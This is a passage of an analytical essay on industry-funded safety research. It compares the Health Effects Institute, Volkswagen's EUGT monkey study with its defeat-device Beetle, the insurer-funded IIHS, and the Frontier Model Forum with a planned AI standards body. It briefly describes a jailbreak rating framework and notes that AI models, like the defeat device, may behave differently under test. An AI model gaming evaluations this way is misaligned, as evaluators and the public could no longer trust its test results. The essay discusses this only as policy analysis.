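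A reanalysis can catch errors in how researchers handled their data, but it can't add data they never collected. If people in dirty cities differed from people elsewhere in some way that nobody recorded, Krewski's figures would have the same flaw. The outcome is also better evidence against industry bias than against bias in general, because it disappointed the carmakers and suited the EPA.

### How EUGT came to test monkeys

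Volkswagen, BMW, Daimler and the parts maker Bosch founded EUGT in 2007. Volkswagen described it as an independent research institute whose members worked as equal partners, in a statement printed in The Car Guide's *BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen on the Hot Seat for Diesel Emissions Testing*. All its money came from the three carmakers. The German newspaper *Bild* put their contributions at $125,000 a year each, according to DW's *Exhaust monkey test backfires on German carmakers* (2018). If so, EUGT's yearly income was less than a tenth of what the EPA alone was giving HEI.

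The carmakers' employees represented them inside EUGT. Daimler's representative was responsible for environmental protection at the company, and BMW's was a lobbyist. EUGT had scientific advisers but no public funder and no equivalent of HEI's separate review committee.

Most of what outsiders know about EUGT's methods comes from a lawsuit by American Volkswagen buyers. ToxicDocs' *Videotaped Deposition of Jacob McDonald* (2017), a transcript in an online archive of industry papers, records the sworn testimony of the scientist who ran the monkey study at the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in Albuquerque. McDonald had met EUGT's Michael Spallek, who had worked for Volkswagen, at an HEI meeting where McDonald was presenting work that Lovelace had done for HEI. Spallek wanted something similar, and McDonald had the impression that the carmakers were modelling EUGT on HEI.

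Their question was fair, because European and American researchers had shown that breathing exhaust from old diesel engines caused short-term inflammation in people, but hardly anyone had repeated the experiments with newer engines. EUGT at first planned to use human volunteers. After the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified diesel exhaust as a carcinogen in 2012, lawyers worried that exposing people to it would lead to lawsuits, and EUGT chose monkeys instead. The EPA stopped paying for similar human experiments around the same time.

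DW repeated a *New York Times* report that the carmakers had designed the research to counter that classification. McDonald denied this and pointed out that the study did not measure cancer risk. A four-hour exposure could not have tested whether diesel exhaust causes cancer, but a favourable result might have improved diesel's image.

### Volkswagen's part in the test

The contract was worth a little over $700,000. Lovelace would expose ten monkeys to clean air, then to exhaust from a new diesel car, then to exhaust from an old diesel vehicle, and look for inflammation in their blood and lungs.

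McDonald had suggested using an old Volkswagen for the comparison. Spallek refused, and McDonald deleted a progress report's statement that the two vehicles should have engines of similar size. McDonald told the lawyers that no other company sold small diesel cars in the United States, so an old vehicle from another maker was bound to have a larger engine. Lovelace bought a 1997 Ford pickup with a 7.3-litre engine, and Volkswagen supplied a Beetle with a 2-litre engine.

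James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, drove the Beetle to the laboratory and helped set up the rollers it would run on. Volkswagen also had a transmitter installed so that Liang could monitor the car's data remotely during the tests. No manufacturer had monitored a study in progress before. McDonald said other engine makers had visited Lovelace to check their equipment but had then left the scientists to do their work.

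The Beetle contained a defeat device, software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, such cars emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA. Lovelace ran the Beetle through a standard government test cycle. Volkswagen's lawyer suggested that small movements of the steering wheel might have switched the software off, but a Lovelace engineer who looked at the readings believed it had been on. Liang later pleaded guilty to his part in the fraud.

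The software made the Beetle look cleaner, but the comparison with the old Ford pickup may have mattered more. In the tunnel where Lovelace mixed exhaust with air, the Beetle's exhaust contained 0.92 parts per million of nitrogen oxides and the Ford's about 170. Multiplying the Beetle's figure by 40, the EPA's multiple, gives about 37, less than a quarter of the Ford's. This is only a rough estimate, because the EPA's multiple applied to the legal limit and not to this reading. Even without the software, the Beetle would probably have looked much cleaner than the 18-year-old truck.

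### Results that changed

Lovelace carried out the exposures in 2015. A draft summary that October said that, contrary to expectations, the new diesel appeared to have caused "great inflammation". One of McDonald's colleagues suggested deleting "great". The draft's main writer later said in an email that he had been trying to "soften the blow" of the results without calling the study bad. In August 2016 McDonald wrote that EUGT had disputed the report "because it did not meet their expectations in terms of outcome". He testified that EUGT had also complained that Lovelace had not made some measurements it had promised.

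The final version reached the opposite conclusion. Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute's *Exposures to Diesel or Alternate Technology Emissions to Evaluate Biological Response* (2017) reported that the old truck's exhaust had increased inflammation and the Beetle's had not. In the accompanying email, McDonald wrote that he had removed the data from washing out the monkeys' lungs because of technical problems. He also asked for the last payment of about $70,000.

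He had a good scientific reason to remove the data. Inflammatory cells in the lungs had risen even after the monkeys breathed clean air, probably because Lovelace had already washed their lungs to get a baseline sample. All ten monkeys also went through the three exposures in the same order, about two weeks apart, so the effects of one could have carried over to the next. But the cut also removed awkward results while the sponsor was withholding money, and a reader can't easily tell how much the science and the money each influenced the decision.

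The remaining data did not support a strong conclusion either. The truck's exhaust raised the activity of three genes in the monkeys' airways, but with ten animals the increases were not statistically significant. Some of the changes in the monkeys' blood also appeared after they breathed clean air.

McDonald testified that the sponsors had pressed him to publish, even after Volkswagen's fraud became public in September 2015, and had tied the last payment to publication. In 2018 DW, citing German media, reported instead that the carmakers had wanted the results kept secret. McDonald's testimony came with supporting emails and is more reliable, at least for the later, favourable version. *Bild* also reported in 2018 that the Beetle had done worse than the truck, which resembles the 2015 draft more than the final report.

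McDonald himself decided not to publish the study. In August 2017, as the buyers' lawyer took him through the evidence, he said he had never connected the scandal with his own test car and that publishing it would now be unethical.

### How the study became public

The buyers' lawyer gave the deposition to journalists, according to National Geographic (2018), and the *New York Times* published the story in January 2018. Volkswagen apologised and suspended its chief lobbyist, Thomas Steg, who had known about the experiment. Daimler suspended the employee who had directed EUGT, and BMW relieved its representative of some duties. Lovelace told DW that it had done no further work with EUGT after learning of Volkswagen's "deception". But in the summer of 2017, McDonald was still sending EUGT revised reports and planning a journal article.

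DieselNet's *Volkswagen animal tests* (2018) defended the research as legitimate and found no sign that industry funding had biased it. The trade website was right that such animal tests are routine, and Lovelace's animal care committee had approved the study. Its defence is much weaker on bias, because the sponsor had supplied the test car, rejected a comparison with its own older model and monitored the experiment. DieselNet also pointed out that EUGT had paid for a study of nitrogen dioxide in human volunteers at a university in Aachen. The researchers published that study in 2016, so EUGT did not suppress everything it funded.

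### What made the difference

The laboratory probably does not explain the different outcomes. In work for HEI, Lovelace had exposed rats to exhaust from newer heavy diesel engines over long periods and found no cancer, and HEI published the result. This was good news for engine makers, so HEI's findings have not always disappointed its industry sponsors.

Under HEI's rules, a committee of scientists would have chosen the monkey study from among competing proposals, whereas Spallek and McDonald worked it out between themselves after a meeting. HEI's review committee would probably have objected to giving every monkey the exposures in the same order. Most importantly, HEI would have had to publish the study with its faults described. Under EUGT's contract, Lovelace could either publish a paper that its own scientist no longer trusted or publish nothing.

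HEI's rules would not necessarily have exposed the defeat device. Buying a Beetle from a dealer would not have helped, because Volkswagen had put the software in millions of ordinary cars. To detect it, the scientists would have had to measure the car's exhaust on the road and compare it with the laboratory readings. Independent committees can judge a study's design and conclusions but still be fooled by a product that behaves differently under test. Evaluators of AI models face the same difficulty.

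Two institutes are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. HEI had government money, more than two dozen industry sponsors, independent committees and a much larger budget, all of which EUGT lacked. Perhaps any body with that many sponsors would resist pressure from one of them, even without a government partner. Volkswagen of America appears on Participedia's undated list of HEI sponsors, which suggests that the company's influence depended partly on the institution it was paying. But Volkswagen also had a fraud to hide, unlike most sponsors.

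The evidence about the two institutes is also uneven. A lawsuit exposed EUGT's emails, while most accounts of HEI's independence come from HEI or from the EPA, which helped found it. HEI's private correspondence might also show some pressure.

### Criticism of HEI and its government money

Congress had early doubts about HEI. At its request, the General Accounting Office's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) examined HEI's internal controls, the credibility of its research and whether it was worth the cost. HEI's structure still has an obvious weakness, because industry sponsors and the EPA can each block a board candidate or stop paying. A board that wants to keep both might avoid subjects likely to drive one away. A rule to publish every result would not prevent this, because it covers only studies that were commissioned.

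The reanalysis also did not end the argument over fine particles, because it could only persuade people who trusted HEI. In 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind the same two studies, because HEI had checked the records without making them public. In 2017 the epidemiologist James Enstrom, using part of the cancer society's data, reported no significant link between fine particles and deaths and accused the original researchers of using the data selectively. The original researchers and Krewski replied that Enstrom had relied on poorer estimates of pollution. Later studies of other populations have mostly supported the link, which is better evidence than any further check of the same records.

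HEI's government funding became less secure in 2025. The administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 54.4 percent, according to EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), a critical report by a network that monitors federal environmental policy. The agency also broke up its Office of Research and Development, as E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reported. That office had handled the partnership with HEI. The EPA's previous grant had supported a research plan that ended in 2025, as these changes began.

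None of this meant the money had stopped, since Congress decides the budget. In its annual report, the Health Effects Institute (2025) thanked its sponsors in government and industry for their "sustained support". It remains unclear how much the EPA will contribute to HEI's plan for 2025 to 2030. If the agency withdrew, HEI could keep its committees and its rule on publication, but carmakers and other companies would pay for most of its core work, and no regulator would have a financial stake in keeping HEI independent of those companies.

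## The car insurers' safety institute

Car insurers, which pay for the damage when cars crash, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars in Virginia. The two diesel institutes instead took money from companies that made the product under study. IIHS relies on one industry as completely as EUGT did and has no government partner to balance it. However, a study that makes cars look safer than they are benefits the carmaker, while an insurer that believes it will charge too little for its policies.

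### How the institute became a research body

Three insurance associations, which together represented 80 percent of the American car insurance market, founded the institute in 1959 to fund highway safety work by universities and other groups. Ten years later its board voted to turn it into a research organisation, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. The new president was William Haddon, a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief. Most safety work at the time aimed to prevent crashes. Haddon thought researchers should also look for ways to limit the harm crashes caused.

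In 1972 the institute gained a data arm, the Highway Loss Data Institute. It collects claims from insurers with more than 85 percent of the private car market and publishes the losses for each make and model. One of its first findings was that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones, although many people believed small cars were better at avoiding crashes.

Insurers need accurate figures like these because they set premiums before they know what a customer will cost. Suppose the typical owner of one model claims $600 a year and the typical owner of another claims $900. An insurer that can't tell the models apart might charge everyone $800. A rival with better data could offer the first group $650 and leave the insurer with customers who pay $800 and claim $900.

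### Airbags and the Supreme Court

Insurers also wanted laws that would make crashes less harmful. The US government required seatbelts in all new cars from the late 1960s, but too few people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, therefore turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without them having to do anything. These were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which attached to the door and closed around the occupant. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and the government ordered carmakers to phase in one or the other between the 1982 and 1984 model years.

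In 1981, under a new administration and with the car industry in financial trouble, NHTSA cancelled the requirement. It had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but the carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. Because the carmakers had chosen this weaker device, NHTSA concluded that the rule might achieve very little at a cost of about $1 billion.

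State Farm, a large car insurer, and the National Association of Independent Insurers sued. The carmakers' association from the smog case, by then called the Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association, defended the cancellation. Justice Byron White (1983) wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, which ruled for the insurers.

The legal question was whether NHTSA had been "arbitrary and capricious". Under that test, a court may not replace an agency's judgement with its own, but the agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. The association argued that courts should be more lenient when an agency cancels a rule than when it makes one. White rejected this because an agency that reverses itself has to explain why its earlier view was wrong.

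NHTSA still accepted that airbags worked. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious solution was to require airbags, but the agency had not discussed that option. The association's side offered reasons against it, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but White refused to consider them because NHTSA had not relied on them. All nine justices agreed on this point.

The justices split 5 to 4 over the belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because those drivers were not typical buyers and their cars would not start until the belts were fastened. The majority accepted this reasoning but said the agency had overlooked inertia. Once reattached, an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so people who wore belts only sometimes would probably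 be protected more often. The four dissenters thought NHTSA had explained itself well enough.

The Court sent the case back to NHTSA without ordering airbags. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole again required airbags or automatic belts. According to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*, she promised to withdraw the rule if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seatbelts. State Farm went back to court over the rule, along with another insurer and an insurers' association, in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Dole*. Congress required airbags in 1991.

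The institute had shown its own airbag crash tests to a congressional committee, and by its own account it lobbied for decades to make airbags mandatory. But the insurers' victory in 1983 did not depend on trust in their research, because White relied on NHTSA's own findings about airbags.

### How many lives the crash tests saved

The institute began grading cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor in 1995. Its first test simulated a head-on crash at 40 mph in which the two cars overlapped by 40 percent of their width. About half the cars earned a marginal or poor grade. Since the 2013 model year, nearly all have earned a good grade.

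In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimated that the improvements carmakers made in response to the front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. They put the value of those lives at $538 billion, with a range of $323 billion to $753 billion. The preprint appeared in June 2026 for the programme's thirtieth anniversary. For each test and each year, the calculation was:

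lives saved = F × E × (G now − G at start) ÷ (1 − E × G now)

F is the number of people who died that year in the relevant kind of crash in rated cars. G is the share of rated cars with a good grade. E is the effectiveness of a good grade, which is 1 minus the ratio of the death rate in cars with a good grade to the death rate in other rated cars.

Suppose 600 people died this year, good cars have half the death rate of the others (so E is 0.5), and the share of good cars has risen from 20 to 80 percent. The formula gives 600 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 300 lives saved. If the share had stayed at 20 percent, 900 people would have died.

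The weak point is the assumption that the share would have stayed at 20 percent. If it would have reached 50 percent anyway, 750 people would have died without the ratings, and the ratings saved 150 lives instead of 300. Carmakers had other reasons to improve their cars. NHTSA had published its own front crash ratings since the late 1970s, added a side test for 1997 models, and issued stricter standards for side impacts in 2007 and for roofs in 2009.

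Schumacher and her co-authors tried to allow for this by counting only cars that already had the relevant safety equipment, such as frontal airbags. They also argued that the government's front test, which was 17 years old when theirs began, had probably had most of its effect by then. These arguments are reasonable, and grades improved quickly after each new test, so the ratings probably deserve much of the credit. But in a 2024 report, NHTSA's researchers mostly declined to credit either testing programme with any number of lives saved, because they had already counted the vehicle improvements separately.

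The effectiveness figures are also rough. Cars rated good tend to be newer, and their drivers may differ from other drivers. An earlier institute study of a front test with a narrower overlap adjusted for such differences and found that drivers of good cars were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor ones. The new estimate for that test is 20 percent for people wearing belts and 25 percent for people without them, even though it compares good cars with a mixture of acceptable, marginal and poor ones, which should produce a smaller gap. That test accounts for only about 3,600 of the lives saved. The total also leaves out unrated cars and deaths where belt use was unknown, which lowers it.

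The dollar range is too narrow because it varies the value of preventing one death but not the number of lives saved. It was calculated by raising and lowering the Transportation Department's value, which rose from $2.7 million in 1999 to $13.7 million in 2024, by 40 percent. If the true number of lives saved were half the estimate, the benefit would be $269 billion, below the bottom of the range.

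The institute was also evaluating its own work. The preprint compares the $538 billion with the $600 million that insurers have contributed, a return of nearly 900 to 1, which is a useful figure for a body that depends on those contributions. Insurers' interest in accurate data gives little protection against an overestimate of lives saved, because they set premiums from claims and would not lose money from the error. The preprint does include its formula and limitations, and outsiders can see how much the result depends on the baseline.

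Carmakers can also focus their improvements on the parts of a car that are tested. The institute introduced the narrower test on the driver's side in 2012, after studying how people were still dying in cars with good ratings. Five years later it added a passenger-side version to make sure both sides improved.

### The dispute over automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In 2016 the institute and NHTSA negotiated a pledge by 20 carmakers to put it in nearly all their vehicles. The carmakers reached the last target this year, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), but the standard was low. A system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

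Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. Most new cars would have to stop without touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, by September 2029. NHTSA expected this to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

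The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, called the rule "practically impossible with available technology". It preferred the European standard, under which a system may reduce the severity of a crash it cannot prevent. The carmakers also asked NHTSA to permit light contact at low speed and to pass a car that succeeded in, for example, five of seven test runs.

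NHTSA (2024) refused. It pointed out that the law allows it to set standards that require new technology, and that one car priced below the market average had met the requirements without being designed to. It also cited the institute's tests at 43.5 mph, in which 10 percent of 2023 models and 56 percent of 2024 models avoided the target on every run.

The association had argued in its petition that even the successful car hit the target on some runs of the hardest test, and that the institute had not tested at higher speeds. The second objection is a good one, because a car needs about twice the distance to stop from 62 mph as from 43.5 mph. But while an association was again telling the regulator what the whole industry could manage, as in the smog case, this time NHTSA also had figures from an outside body that had tested the companies' products.

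The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) announced a lawsuit on January 17, 2025, three days before the administration changed. The association said it supported automatic emergency braking and objected only to the rule. The court paused the case in February 2025 at the new administration's request, and it was still paused in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

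On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA explained that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that 2025 models had struggled in preliminary tests at high speed and in low light. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is formally published, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. A House bill, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, would write the 2029 date into law.

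The institute had wanted an earlier date, and when the rule came out its president, David Harkey, said that carmakers could feasibly comply "far sooner" than 2029 (IIHS, 2024). But on December 2, 2026, the institute reported the proposed delay without criticising it, in an article that mainly congratulated the carmakers on meeting their pledge. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition that includes insurance companies, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), partly because 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That figure is weak support for the claim, since a system can satisfy the 2016 pledge and fall far short of the rule.

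Neither side has proved its case on timing. A jump from 10 to 56 percent in one year makes "practically impossible" hard to believe, and the chemical industry's similar warnings about vinyl chloride turned out to be wrong. The 2025 results count only slightly against Harkey's optimism, because those cars went on sale about five years before the 2029 deadline. Carmakers also had less reason to hurry once the government began reconsidering the rule.

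### Grades for partial automation

In March 2024 the institute began grading the safeguards that keep drivers paying attention while they use partial driving automation, in which the car steers within its lane and keeps its distance but the driver must still watch the road. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The acceptable one was Lexus's Teammate. General Motors' Super Cruise and one Nissan system were marginal, and the poor ones included Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Beta), according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024).

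To earn a good grade, a system has to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, give several kinds of increasingly urgent alerts, involve the driver in lane changes, and switch off automated features if the seatbelt is unfastened. At least one system did well in each category, which suggests that every requirement could be met. Automotive Fleet noted that the Tesla software tested was already out of date because the company had changed it in a recall.

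The institute chose the criteria, and a poor grade doesn't show that a car crashes more often. Harkey said more broadly that there was "little evidence" that partial automation made driving safer. He had no obvious financial reason to play down a real benefit, because insurers would save money if partial automation reduced crashes. The institute isn't hostile to automation in general, since in July 2026 it reported that Waymo's driverless vehicles had crash rates 68 percent lower than those of human drivers.

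### When insurers' interests part from the public's

Insurers pay for dents and stolen cars as well as injuries, so the institute works on those too. Its early bumper tests led to the first federal bumper standard, and its data arm publishes theft losses. A death can cost an insurer relatively little. If a driver's policy pays at most $100,000 to a victim's family, the insurer bears less than 1 percent of $13.7 million, the value the Transportation Department assigned to preventing a death in 2024. Insurers still want fewer deaths, but their payments understate how much those deaths matter.

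Insurers also don't pay for the safety equipment in new cars, except to repair it. Carmakers and their customers would have paid most of the $1 billion for passive restraints, and they will pay for better brakes. An insurer can therefore support a strict rule or an early deadline at little cost to itself, so its view of what is feasible deserves less weight than its crash data. The institute has also supported red light cameras and limits on teenage drivers, which inconvenience drivers rather than insurers, and a traffic ticket may give an insurer grounds to raise a premium. But the institute's data arm has also published a finding that is awkward for a safety organisation, that state bans on texting and handheld phones had not reduced crashes.

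An insurer can also protect itself without making anyone safer. It can charge more to cover a dangerous car model, or it can write an exclusion, a clause stating that the policy will not pay for a named kind of loss. Companies that insure AI products can also write exclusions. Over longer periods premiums tend to follow claims, so a large fall in crashes would leave the industry with less business.

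The institute's mission covers cars, drivers and roads, but not whether insurers settle claims fairly or pass on the savings from safer cars. On those questions, its funders would have as much reason to slant the evidence as carmakers have on exhaust emissions.

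## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards body

Leading American AI developers do much of their joint safety work through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they fund. Three of them also plan a separate body that would write standards for the industry. The Forum's members sell the models whose dangers it studies, so its funding looks more like that of EUGT, the carmakers' diesel institute, than that of the crash-testing institute that insurers fund because crashes cost them money. A lawsuit exposed EUGT's emails, but no court has made the Forum release its files, so any judgement of it has to rest on its public record.

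### How the Forum is run

In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. One was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards (White House, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then announced the Frontier Model Forum, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

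The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three conditions for membership: the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. Companies demonstrate their safety record through documentation, review processes and research, which show how a company works but not how often its models cause harm. The report mentions no audits of members and no penalty for falling short. The chemical makers' code also lacked penalties, and it attracted the dirtier companies.

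The board has six members, one from each company. Four work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. This makes sense for a body that deals with governments, and the companies' technical staff contribute through working groups. But nobody on the board comes from outside the industry, whereas at HEI, the diesel institute with government funding, independent scientists choose and review the studies.

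The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, an average of half a million dollars per member. A decade ago, the EPA alone gave HEI about $5 million a year. The Forum's budget is enough for a small staff to convene experts and write papers, but probably not for much testing of its own.

### What it publishes

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports released by the end of July 2026. Most are about biological weapons, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, or "frontier AI frameworks", in which a company states which capabilities it would consider dangerous and what it would do if a model had them.

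The Forum also addresses the US government openly and under its own name. It has filed five comments, four of them with the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the institute's AI centre. On June 4, 2026, it gave its only listed congressional testimony, to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report published by the Frontier Model Forum in April 2025, covers tests that are meant to find out whether a model could increase risks to public safety and security, according to the Forum's website. The examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and "some categories of advanced autonomous behavior", meaning a model that acts on its own.

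This definition leaves out many harms already blamed on AI, such as discrimination in hiring, false information, and chatbots that encourage vulnerable users to hurt themselves. It also concerns what a model can do, which is only part of the risk. A model that can give detailed information about viruses may be safe to release if its safeguards work. The Forum covers safeguards in a separate report.

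The report is a snapshot of "emerging industry practices", according to the website, and would be useful to companies new to this kind of testing. But a standard based on what companies already do is unlikely to show that they all do too little. The carmakers' 2016 pledge on automatic braking had a similar weakness.

There is also little reason for a survey of common practice to name a company whose tests are worse than the others'. The annual report lists the first four technical reports but does not identify any member as having fallen short in any way.

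The Forum deals with thresholds in other papers. According to the annual report, its May 2025 brief on biology describes an emerging consensus on the point at which a model's abilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". A company whose model passes that point is expected to consider doing more, but the wording does not commit it to withhold the model or tell anyone. The chemical makers' committee weakened the Michigan report in a similar way, but here the companies wrote the mild version themselves, and nobody has shown that they softened a stronger one.

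### Which results the public sees

In March 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers for sharing the results of biological safety tests. Companies would publish some results, give others only to trusted experts, and keep the rest private.

Companies have good reason not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a model helped someone grow a dangerous virus could help the next person who tries. The brief also refers to "attention hazards", the risk that publicity about a danger will give people the idea of exploiting it.

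The company that ran the test would also benefit commercially from keeping a bad result private. An outsider who sees no result can't tell whether it was dangerous, whether it was embarrassing, or whether there was one at all. Drug researchers solved part of this problem by registering trials in advance, and AI companies could do the same without revealing anything dangerous. A public entry could state that a company tested whether a named model could help with virology on a certain date and that the result went to government experts. The annual report does not mention any such register.

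### The jailbreak rating framework

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to provide help that its safeguards are supposed to block. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks, which it describes in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover, then combine the scores into a tier. Suppose one jailbreak makes a model write working attack code for almost any target but takes an expert weeks to find. Another is a single sentence copied from a website, but it produces only advice that a textbook already contains. Two companies might disagree about which to fix first, but with a shared scale they could at least see why.

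The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. Until then, nobody knows whether the scale works. The Forum has labelled the framework preliminary and invited public comments until December 21, 2026. It will review the comments "in consultation with our members".

Companies helped write the scale that measures their own products, and a company could point to a low rating to justify leaving a jailbreak unfixed. That doesn't mean they set the scale too low. Members also have a reason to want an accurate scale, since they have limited staff and would rather not assign them to harmless jailbreaks.

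The framework rates jailbreaks and does not rank companies, whereas the insurers' crash grades let buyers compare cars. In its announcement, the Forum did not promise to publish ratings or to report how many serious jailbreaks each member's models have suffered. Executives from five companies praised the framework in the announcement, but without such figures, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it made any of their models safer.

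### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for outside research. The donors were the investor Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. According to the Forum's annual report, the fund had $12 million. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025.

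These rounds total about $9.2 million, but the Forum's executive director wrote that it had allocated more than $10 million. The difference may come from separate grants for biology research that the Forum announced in June 2025.

At first the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over and awarded the second round itself. So a body whose board consists entirely of AI companies now runs a fund for research into the dangers of AI. The annual report does not explain who selects the grantees. Who selects them matters more than whether anyone edits the results, because the tobacco companies' committee influenced the evidence mainly by choosing what to fund.

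The fund's best-known project so far is reassuring because it produced an alarming result about a funder's own product. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. In 2025 SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took the test. OpenAI had helped pay for the fund. According to the annual report, the questions are now available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

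Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models would help someone carry out a bacterial attack. When the annual report came out, the prompts and related papers were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. The review is sensible, but it lets the reviewers delay a finding, and the annual report does not identify the reviewers or give a time limit. The review would be easier to trust if the reviewers came from outside the companies and published a list of what they had held back.

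### Sharing threats in private

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, and threats from people trying to steal models or tamper with them. The agreement also covers "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make weapons, attack computer networks or act independently.

A company that finds a jailbreak in its own model normally has little to gain by warning a rival whose model may have the same flaw, unless it expects warnings in return. An agreement to share such findings makes that exchange possible, and the rival may then fix the weakness before attackers try it on its model. This is probably the Forum's most useful function and the one a government regulator would find hardest to replace.

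In 1972 American chemical companies shared the vinyl chloride results under a pledge of secrecy. The AI companies' agreement to share information about capabilities of concern isn't a pledge of secrecy, and the Forum's stated aim is to share information with government and civil society too. But only the members signed the agreement, and the annual report doesn't give the number of warnings they have exchanged or mention any duty to pass them on to officials. The Forum could publish the number of warnings in each category every year without helping an attacker.

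### The planned Standards Authority

The Forum gives advice, which members may ignore. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body for the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a standards body, funded by the AI companies, that would examine the most advanced models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous.

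Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing an AI safety standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

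The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If these accounts are right, the companies didn't choose to avoid federal oversight, though they would now have much more freedom than under the plan they first supported.

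According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The list does not include coordinating a slowdown. The working group was still debating whether the Authority should test models itself, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing but may lack the resources to keep up.

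The working group had discussed several well-known people for the top jobs, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was Joe Biden's science adviser. One candidate for scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The group had not yet contacted some of these people. Respected leaders would make the Authority more credible, but the three companies would still have chosen them, whereas HEI's board members also need the EPA's approval.

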